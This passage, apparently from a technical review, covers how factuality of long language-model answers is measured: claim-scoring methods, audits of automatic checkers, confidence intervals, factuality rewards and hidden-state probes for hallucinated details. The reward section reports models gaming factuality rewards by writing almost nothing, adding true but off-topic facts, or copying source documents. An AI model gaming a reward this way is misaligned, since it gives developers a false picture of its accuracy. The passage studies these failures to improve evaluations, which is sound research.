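The graph-based method also splits the samples into claims, then links each distinct claim to the answers that imply it. Claims that are more central in this network get higher scores. The question-based method turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model to state its confidence in each claim.

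To measure AUC, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives the range across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Question-based | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

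The claim-response method was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For an answer with 25 claims, it requires only about 11 extra model outputs, compared with 31 for the graph-based method and 176 for the question-based one. Using more than five samples added almost nothing to its AUC. Scoring whole sentences worked less well than scoring claims, with a highest AUC of 0.72.

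Some methods were good at ranking claims but gave misleading probabilities. PageRank, one version of the graph-based method, had an AUC of 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 0.71, which implies that most of its scores were close to zero even though 72% of the claims were true. The claim-response method's ECE on biographies was between 0.10 and 0.15, so its scores are only rough estimates of probability.

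Bouchard and colleagues then used the scores to remove doubtful claims. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. The penalty score rises from −12 to 30 at t = 0.75, but falls from 44 to 40 at t = 0.5, where the lost facts outweigh the avoided errors. The researchers also warn that an edited answer appears more confident because doubtful claims are deleted rather than flagged, which could lead readers to trust the remaining errors.

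All the methods that compare samples can give a false claim a high score, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. The two datasets don't specifically test for misconceptions, and the science and geography questions cover subjects with unusually long Wikipedia articles. The results may therefore overstate how well the methods work on subjects where models have learned popular myths or have very little knowledge.

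Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, report a different ranking. They also used FActScore biographies, but stated confidence had the highest AUC of any method for both models they tested, at 0.70 for Llama 3 8B and 0.72 for GPT-4o mini. Bouchard and colleagues' AUC for GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was not much lower, at 0.66, but the claim-response method reached 0.77. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which other methods each study tested. Many of those in *TruthTorchLM* were designed for short answers, and its software can adapt such methods by turning claims into questions, an approach that did badly in Bouchard and colleagues' study. Yaldiz and colleagues also labelled claims with SAFE's web searches instead of Wikipedia.

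### Training models to express doubt

Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence as it writes. *LoVeC* (2025) does this for long answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. According to *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), earlier methods of this kind mostly gave one confidence score per answer, which can't show readers which claims to doubt. That paper trains the model to reason about how uncertain it is of each claim.

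*Think Through Uncertainty* also separates training for calibration from training for factual accuracy, because the two interfered with each other when earlier work combined them. A model can improve its calibration without becoming more accurate by lowering its confidence in a false claim instead of correcting it. It could also improve its calibration by writing only about easy facts, so an evaluator should compare both the calibration error and the number of supported claims before and after training.

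## Testing whether the evaluation can be trusted

An automatic checker can make mistakes when it splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence or judges a claim. Before relying on its scores, an evaluator should compare the checker's labels with human labels and review any disagreements. The evaluator can then plant known errors, repeat the evaluation and use a second judge.

### Agreement with human labels

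Wei and colleagues tested SAFE, their web-searching checker, on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies, which crowd workers had already labelled. SAFE's labels matched the crowd workers' for 72.0% of the claims, at a twentieth of the cost. They then re-examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements and found that SAFE was right four times as often as the crowd workers.

If exactly one label was right in each dispute, SAFE was wrong in about 20% of disputes and the crowd workers in about 80%. Disputed claims made up 28% of the total, so SAFE mislabelled at least 5.6% of all claims and the crowd workers at least 22.4%. These are minimums because both could have given a claim the same wrong label. The comparison may be unfair to the crowd workers, who had to reject true claims that Wikipedia didn't mention, whereas SAFE could find support elsewhere.

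These results are good evidence that SAFE can replace crowd workers for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They don't show that it can replace experts, since checking a date of birth needs no specialist knowledge.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading, since a checker that accepts everything will match most of the human labels if most of the claims are true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

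κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Amatya and colleagues had two team members label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The two team members matched each other on only 78%, with a kappa of 0.50, so the human labels were also uncertain.

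VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that had support. Where the two people agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose it accepts 50 of 100 claims. At these rates, about 66 of the claims have support (0.97 × 50 + 0.35 × 50), so a reported precision of 50% would be 16 points too low. This figure is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the two people disagreed, but it shows why an audit should report accuracy separately for accepted and rejected claims.

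Amatya and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model that filtered out irrelevant claims. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The 4-to-15-point drop in precision they measured after filtering is therefore an upper limit.

Human labels are slow to collect. For FACTORY, Chen and colleagues let annotators correct the extracted claims before judging them, and each sentence took about 12 minutes. At that rate, labeling 100 sentences from one model would take about 20 hours.

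### Revising labels when a checker disputes them

When a checker and a human expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* using deep research reports, which are long documents that AI systems write after searching many sources. They recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialties, such as public health and control theory. About a quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. Most were sentences from the reports to which the researchers had added an error, and the rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source.

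Without help, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the test items correctly. Rejecting every item would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. The experts must therefore have missed at least 33 of these errors, even though part of their pay depended on passing the hidden test. There were 15 reports, at three per expert, which implies that only five experts took part.

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark for such reports should not treat the experts' first labels as final. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, has four steps:

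1. A checker labels every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its label differs from the current one, it submits its own label with evidence and a written reason.
3. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares the two reasons and changes the label if the checker's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels and save them as a new version of the benchmark.

The same experts audited three checkers in turn. The experts' accuracy on the test items rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The next table shows the results of the first audit as percentages of the test items.

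| Expert's first label | Checker's label | Expert's label after the audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8 |

The checker labeled 73% of the items correctly, so the experts did better with its evidence than either did alone. They probably improved because of that evidence and not just because they looked at each claim twice, since they never corrected a label when the checker was wrong too. The method can't catch errors that the expert and the checker share, because those errors never come up for review.

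Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, the first round of labelling accounted for about two thirds of the work, and the audits took less work as the number of disputes fell. Huang and colleagues estimate that auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as the accuracy from auditing them all. About a month later, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims and gave the same label 92.7% of the time.

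SAFE's results on biographies carry over poorly to expert subjects. On the finished benchmark, SAFE judged only 55.9% of the sentences correctly and rejected about 59% of the supported ones. Accepting every sentence would have been slightly more accurate, since roughly 60% were supported. Technical claims often depend on evidence from several parts of a paper, which short search extracts don't contain. Splitting sentences into claims also made the test harder for SAFE, because a sentence failed if SAFE rejected any claim in it.

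DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, reads the retrieved documents in more detail and scored 83.4%. Versions of it also served as challengers in the last two audits, so some labels are based on arguments it produced. This gives it an advantage over checkers not used in the audits, but probably not enough to explain its 27-point lead over SAFE. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions could fit the benchmark to the checkers' style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

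Reviewing only the labels that differ from a checker's verdicts also makes the checker look more accurate. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after such a review. It could not have fallen, because the researchers did not re-examine the labels that matched. An evaluator should therefore also review a random sample of the matching labels.

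### Planting errors and correcting the score

Researchers can also plant errors to measure how often an automatic checker misses false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label details such as names, dates and citations in long answers. They counted a detail as false if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient to support it, and used the labels to train probes.

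The labels were tested on Wikipedia passages that a model had reworded in a conversational style. The model then inserted subtle errors, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation, and the location of each error was recorded. Across 100 texts, the labelling pipeline caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

An evaluator can use these two rates to correct a score. Let d be the share of false details that the pipeline catches, f the share of true details that it wrongly flags, and t the unknown share of details that are false. The share it flags in a new text should then be:

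flagged = d × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (flagged − f) / (d − f)

If the pipeline flags 25% of the details, the implied share of false ones is (0.25 − 0.158)/(0.806 − 0.158), or about 14%. Out of 1,000 details, about 142 would be false and 858 true. The pipeline would flag about 114 of the false ones and 136 of the true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

The correction assumes that both error rates carry over from the test texts to the new text, and small changes in the rates matter. If the pipeline wrongly flagged 10% of true details instead of 15.8%, the estimated share of false details would be 21%. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the estimate would be 8%. If the pipeline flagged fewer than 15.8% of all details in the new text, the formula would give a negative share, a clear sign that the rates don't apply to that text.

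These results probably don't carry over exactly to answers written in practice. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the claims models usually make. For an obscure subject, the pipeline would more often find too little evidence, and so would flag more true details. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by studying the mistakes in real research reports and then planting errors of the same kinds, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

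The evaluator also has to count details consistently. Obeso and colleagues' pipeline correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out, so the 175 errors it missed were all details that it never picked out. The figure of 14% therefore applies if the 25% is a share of all the details in the text. If the 25% is instead a share of the details that the pipeline picked out, the detection rate for errors among those details is 100%, and the implied share of them that are false is (0.25 − 0.158)/(1 − 0.158), or about 11%.

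The pipeline appeared similarly reliable when checked against human labels. One person independently labelled 50 details and agreed with the pipeline on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

### Repeat runs and a second judge

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so an evaluation that relies on one should be run twice on some of the answers. When Amatya and colleagues did this with VeriScore, the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. An answer's precision can stay the same even if the list changes, but if a second run on the same answers reverses which model scores higher, the first result is little evidence that one model is better.

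A second judge can reveal a bias that the first judge repeats on every run. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 label 224 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had already labelled. The measured AUC of their detectors changed by only about 0.01. This is encouraging, but Anthropic developed both models, so they may share biases. A judge from another developer would be a stronger test.

Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge of short answers to TruthfulQA, which changed up to a third of the labels even though OpenAI developed both models. The two largest drops in accuracy remained, so these were probably real. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 83.4% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 81.5% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two models gave the same labels, so an evaluator should compare their labels claim by claim.

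Changing only the judge does not test for errors that come from the evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. If a ranking depends this much on the evidence, the evaluator should report both rankings.

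### Calculating an interval

Even with a perfect checker, a score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to ask. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, but it will be too narrow if the evaluator treats every claim as an independent observation. Claims in the same answer share a subject, and a model that gets one fact about a chemist wrong is more likely to get other facts about her wrong. The checker may also use the same search results for several claims, so one misleading page can affect several labels.

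Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 40 claims each, and 80% of the 4,000 claims are true. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval would be about 80% ± 1.2 points. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is ρ and each answer has m claims, the effective number of independent claims is:

effective number = total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the 4,000 claims are equivalent to about 816 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±2.7 points, so a two-point lead might be due to chance.

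The evaluator doesn't need to know the correlation to calculate an interval. A method called the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole answers:

1. Record the numbers of supported and total claims for each of the N answers.
2. Draw N answers at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from the drawn answers, always keeping all the claims of an answer together.
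4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and sort the scores.
5. Remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining scores span the 95% interval.

For example, three answers might have 45 of 50, 20 of 40 and 9 of 10 claims supported, for a combined precision of 74%. A draw that includes the first answer twice and the third once gives 99/110, or 90%. A draw that includes the second answer twice and the third once gives 49/90, or 54%. This wide range shows that 100 claims from three answers give a poor estimate of the model's general precision.

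To compare two models, the evaluator should draw questions rather than answers and use both models' answers to each drawn question. This pairing keeps a few hard questions from counting against only one model. Each draw gives a difference between the models, and if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should draw questions about the same person or document as a group.

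Amatya and colleagues used this paired method with 10,000 draws to compare models trained for factuality with the original model. They also applied Holm's correction, because about one in 20 comparisons can be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. The correction tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. On long answers, only two improvements remained significant after the correction: a gain of 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies after irrelevant claims were filtered out, and higher precision for a model that wrote almost nothing after training.

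These intervals don't account for the checker's errors, because every draw reuses the same labels. An evaluator who corrects the score using an audit like Obeso and colleagues' can also resample the audit texts and recalculate d, f and the corrected score for each draw.

### When the score becomes a training reward

When developers use a factuality score as a reward in reinforcement learning, any weakness in the score matters more because the model can learn to exploit it. For instance, if the reward is precision alone, the model can learn to write less.

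In an extreme example, Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FAITH, a method whose reward suits short questions with a known answer, and the model almost stopped writing. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original model. It had the highest precision of the six models, at 37.4%, but the lowest F1@20.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, observed a milder version of the same problem. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with several rewards. One gave a point only if every sentence in the answer had support, and another gave credit for covering a list of key points written for each question. The combined reward weighted full support at 0.5, coverage at 0.4, and whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model at 0.1.

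| Reward | Answers with full support (%) | Coverage of key points (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 |
| Full support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model wrote less and covered fewer key points. Much of the gain could come from the shorter answers. The original model's share was 21.4%, which implies an accuracy of about 91% per claim if errors are independent. At that accuracy, cutting the answers to an average of 11.7 claims would by itself raise the share to about 32%.

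The combined reward improved both support and coverage. A second model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern. Its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6 when the reward counted only support, but only to 17.8 with the combined reward. The training reward and the test both used lists of key points written by language models, so part of the gain in coverage may be specific to such lists. However, the combined reward also improved both models' results on two outside tests, one of them in creative writing.

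Rewarding detail creates a different problem, because a model can add true facts that don't answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered information on immigration law instead, and gave many correct facts about it. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

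Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

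| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

An evaluator who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims might choose the model rewarded for precision and detail, whose answers did worst when GPT-4o judged them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that this model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. Including relevance in the reward fixed this but lowered precision by about six points, and the problem returned when detail had a high weight.

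The precision reward did not make these answers less detailed, probably because of the 1 in its denominator. An answer with one supported claim and no errors earns 1/2, while one with 45 supported claims out of 50 earns 45/51, or 0.88. Adding the 1 removes most of the incentive to write a single safe sentence, but not the incentive to go off topic.

Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward, under the name FactGRPO, and could not reproduce the gains. In the original set-up, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the training steps, so their result doesn't refute the original one. However, the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims, which casts doubt on the relevance term.

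A model that answers from supplied documents can also score well by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding (2026)* treats this as another way of gaming the reward and gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself. It also tests each sentence against the question alone to remove trivial claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a reward for readable answers and a penalty for excessive length.

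A model can game the evaluation most simply by making fewer claims, which a developer can detect by counting claims before and after training. *Features as Rewards (2026)* reports 63.4 claims per answer for its trained model and 63.6 for the original, so the trained model did not reduce its errors this way. The Leon Wildes answer would pass this check, however, so the developer also needs to measure relevance.

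The final test should use a different checker from the one that supplied the reward, because a model can learn to exploit a particular checker's mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama models to check claims and judge relevance during training, then used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o for the final test. Both claim checkers follow VeriScore's method, so they could still make the same mistakes. Because of the cost, the researchers did not have people check the answers. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800.

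## Detecting false details from hidden states as the answer is written

Checkers that search for evidence are too slow to run while a model is writing. VeriScore, for example, takes about 100 seconds for a typical answer. Such checkers also must wait for a complete sentence before extracting a claim. A probe avoids these delays by using the hidden states that the model already computes as it writes. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score how likely each token in a long answer is to belong to a false detail.

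### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states for text they have already labelled as true or false. Software then adjusts the weights w and the constant b until hidden states from false text tend to get higher probabilities than those from true text. This training doesn't change the language model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that such a probe takes less than half a millisecond to run once the hidden states are available.

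The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random false detail scores higher than a random true one. Suppose two false details score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false detail scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. To flag details, an evaluator also has to choose a cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more false details but also flags more true ones, so Obeso and colleagues also report the share of false details the probe catches when it flags 10% of the true ones.

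### From labelled details to a trained probe

Obeso and colleagues collected long answers from five models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts from LongFact and LongFact++. Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled the details in each answer using web searches, and details it could not verify counted as false. It had to copy each detail word for word so that software could find the same tokens in the answer. The median detail was five tokens long.

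Each token within a detail was given that detail's label, and tokens outside any detail were labeled not false. Because most tokens fall outside the details, those inside were given ten times the weight. The probe used the hidden states from a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Giving every token in a false detail the same label creates a problem. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the error may lie entirely in the last token, "02", but ordinary training would also push the probe to give "born" a high score. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

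loss = (1 − ω) × (total loss over all tokens) + ω × (total loss over the highest-scoring token in each detail)

For a token that should score high, the loss is −ln p. If the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their losses add up to about 6.3 before weighting, mostly because of the first three. The second term uses only the highest score, 0.9, so its loss is about 0.1. If the detail is true, the second term instead pushes the highest score down, which keeps all the scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the most informative ones.

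In a second version, Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the layers before the probe. The adapters make the hidden states more useful for detection, but they can change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained without a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2%, and the AUC was less than 0.01 lower than without it.

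### Comparison with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. To apply it to a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut off the text just before each detail and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 grouped continuations that implied each other, so that "in 1911" and "during 1911" would count as the same. If p is the share of the continuations in a group, then:

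semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

If all ten continuations give the year as 1911, the entropy is 0. If six give 1911, three give 1910 and one gives 1903, the entropy is about 0.90, which suggests that the model is uncertain about the year. The table shows the AUC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
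| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did best on all four sets, including HealthBench and MATH, which they had not seen in training. Semantic entropy also takes more compute, since it requires ten continuations for every detail. It probably does worse on long answers because a sentence can continue in many correct ways. For example, ten continuations of "Curie worked with" could name several real colleagues and produce high entropy with no errors.

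The TriviaQA results probably overstate how well the methods would do on ordinary trivia, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. For long answers, the researchers treated Claude's labels as correct in both training and testing, so an AUC of 0.90 partly measures how well the probe predicts those labels.

Asking the models whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked much less well. The AUC was 0.81–0.89 on trivia but only 0.58–0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped. Hidden states therefore contained evidence of errors that asking the models did not reliably reveal.

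### Training on long answers and on other models' text

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, so it would save work if a probe trained on short trivia answers could also check long answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained only on long answers transferred better, with an AUC on trivia within 0.05 of that of probes trained on short answers. Labelling long answers is therefore worth the extra work for an evaluator who wants to check them.

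Probes also worked on text from other models. The researchers fed each model's answers through the other four and used those models' probes to score them. The AUC was usually 0.02–0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text. Probes can therefore check answers from a model whose hidden states are unavailable, though a second model has to process the text.

A probe that works on text its model did not write can't depend only on signs that a model is making something up. It must also use how well the text fits what the model processing it has learned. Probes on larger models did better, which is consistent with larger models having more knowledge to compare the text with, but their adapters were also larger.

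### Stopping an answer when the score is high

A probe can also stop the model before it finishes a false answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Whenever the probe scored a token above a cut-off, the software stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B with a cut-off of 0.5, converted to answers per 100 questions.

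| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe prevented about 45 wrong answers but also 12 correct ones. Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm errors do. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the total rises from −34 to about zero, which is no better than refusing every question. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the correct answers too large for practical use.

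Stopping at the first flagged detail would work even less well for long answers. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of true details, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 40 true details has a 1.5% chance of reaching the end. Marking the doubtful details or having the model reconsider them would make more sense.

### What the probes miss

On LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the false details in Llama 3.3 70B's answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. The linear probe caught 65% and semantic entropy 39%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 details were false, the probe with adapters would catch about 145 of them and miss about 55. It would also flag 80 true details, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

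These rates cover only the details that Claude had marked, so they leave out any false alarms on ordinary words elsewhere in the answer. Some apparent mistakes may come from the labels, because Claude's pipeline missed about one in five planted errors and flagged some unchanged details. Because unverifiable details counted as false in training, an evaluator can't tell from a high score whether a detail is wrong or just obscure.

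Some errors contain no false name or date. In "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein", both people are real but the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues told Claude to judge each detail in its context, and it sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not trace the error to a single name. The probes can therefore learn to catch some false relations, but the method doesn't target them. It also can't flag omissions, such as an answer's failure to explain why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower, because a missing fact has no tokens to score.

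### Later probes

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn more complex patterns. They trained both kinds of probe on Qwen2.5 7B, using the labelled LongFact answers that Obeso and colleagues had released. They report that the neural network raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but that the linear probe did slightly better on HealthBench (0.965 versus 0.955).

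These figures are weak evidence that the more complex probe is better. The reported AUC equals the reported accuracy to four decimal places in every row, although the two measures should rarely match. If the figures are accuracies, a probe could score well by labelling almost every token as true, since false tokens are rare. On an expanded version of LongFact, for example, the neural probe had an accuracy of 94% but detected only 8% of the false tokens. At a false alarm rate of 10% on LongFact, it detected 70% of the false tokens, compared with 69% for the simpler probe. These rates are also for tokens rather than whole details, so they aren't comparable with Obeso and colleagues' results.

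*Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested probes in more realistic conditions. It trained one probe on Gemma 3 12B to find checkable details and another to judge whether each one was false. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on details that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked. In live use, the first probe found the details instead, and the hidden states came from a further-trained version of Gemma. There, 85–88% of the details the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56–61% of all false details. A probe with a high AUC on premarked details can therefore still miss many errors in live use.

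The software asked the model to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged detail instead of stopping the answer. In one test, the model correctly fixed 22% of the false details that the probes caught and withdrew another 36%. Together, these made up about a third of all the false details. The whole system, including the further training, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Much of this reduction came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model more accurate as it continued writing. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, so a different checker might find a smaller improvement.

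Text-based detectors have also improved. *Enoki* (2026) compares several on HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies by ChatGPT in which each name, date or phrase has its own label. Asking GPT-5.2 to find the errors gave an AUC of 0.78, and Enoki's best method reached 0.80. Obeso and colleagues did not report results on this set, so these figures don't show whether probes are better. A probe would need a second model to read the biographies, because ChatGPT's hidden states aren't public. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies this approach to individual stretches of text, whereas Grounding Probes gives the whole answer one score.

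### Whether a probe trained on one task works on another

A truth direction is a single set of probe weights that would work for every subject if models represented truth the same way in all of them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to zero, so they consistently scored true sentences as false and false ones as true.

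The early layers seem to have represented the difference between affirmative and negative wording more strongly than truth. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, which supports using a later layer, as Obeso and colleagues did. However, the best layer depended on the task. True and false statements of simple facts became separable in early layers, while arithmetic and counting needed later ones. Probes also transferred less well to problems with several steps, and instructions to judge correctness changed the directions that the probes learned. Methods that combine many layers don't require choosing a single one.

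*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested probes on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common true-or-false probes transferred poorly between these subjects. They also labelled statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as true or false with high confidence. A probe that used every token and had a third label, "neither", got better results. Such a label could help with long answers, where a model often writes about subjects it has learned little about.

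Probes sometimes transfer between domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes some directions that separate true from false statements in all the domains it tested, and others that work in one domain but are close to guessing elsewhere. This fits Obeso and colleagues' results, in which probes trained on varied long answers also worked on medical answers and mathematics. Training on many kinds of text may favour the directions that transfer, whereas training only on sentences about cities would not.

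Common misconceptions are a more serious problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished between false answers that have no basis in what a model has learned and false answers that come from a false association in its training text. They found that when a model gives the second kind, its hidden states are similar to those when it recalls a fact correctly. A probe might therefore catch an invented date of birth but miss the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. An AUC of 0.90 on LongFact doesn't rule this out, because the LongFact prompts don't specifically target misconceptions.

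### What a probe score can replace

A probe can replace some of the searches in an evaluation by showing which details to check first. In the example with 1,000 details, an evaluator who searched only for the 225 flagged ones would run less than a quarter of the searches and find about 145 of the 200 errors. About 7% of the other 775 details would be false, compared with 20% overall. By also checking a random sample of those 775, the evaluator could estimate how many errors the probe missed and correct the model's overall score.

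Probes can also provide a cheap reward during training. *Features as Rewards* reports that its probe rewards cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The final test of the trained model still needs a separate checker that uses evidence.

A probe score can't replace evidence about whether a particular claim is true, especially if the claim is a popular myth, and it doesn't measure informativeness. Average probe scores are also a poor way to rank models, because Obeso and colleagues' probes detected errors better in text from smaller models than in text from larger ones. An evaluator comparing models should check a sample of details from each one to measure the probe's error rates for that model.

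## Following the path of internal states through an answer

A probe scores a token from its hidden state at one layer, but the model updates that state at every layer and then repeats the process for the next token. Researchers have therefore tested whether the whole sequence of states, called an internal trajectory, indicates errors better than any single state. Much of the evidence comes from answers that the model did not write, so it is only indirect evidence about long answers.

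### Paths across layers and across tokens

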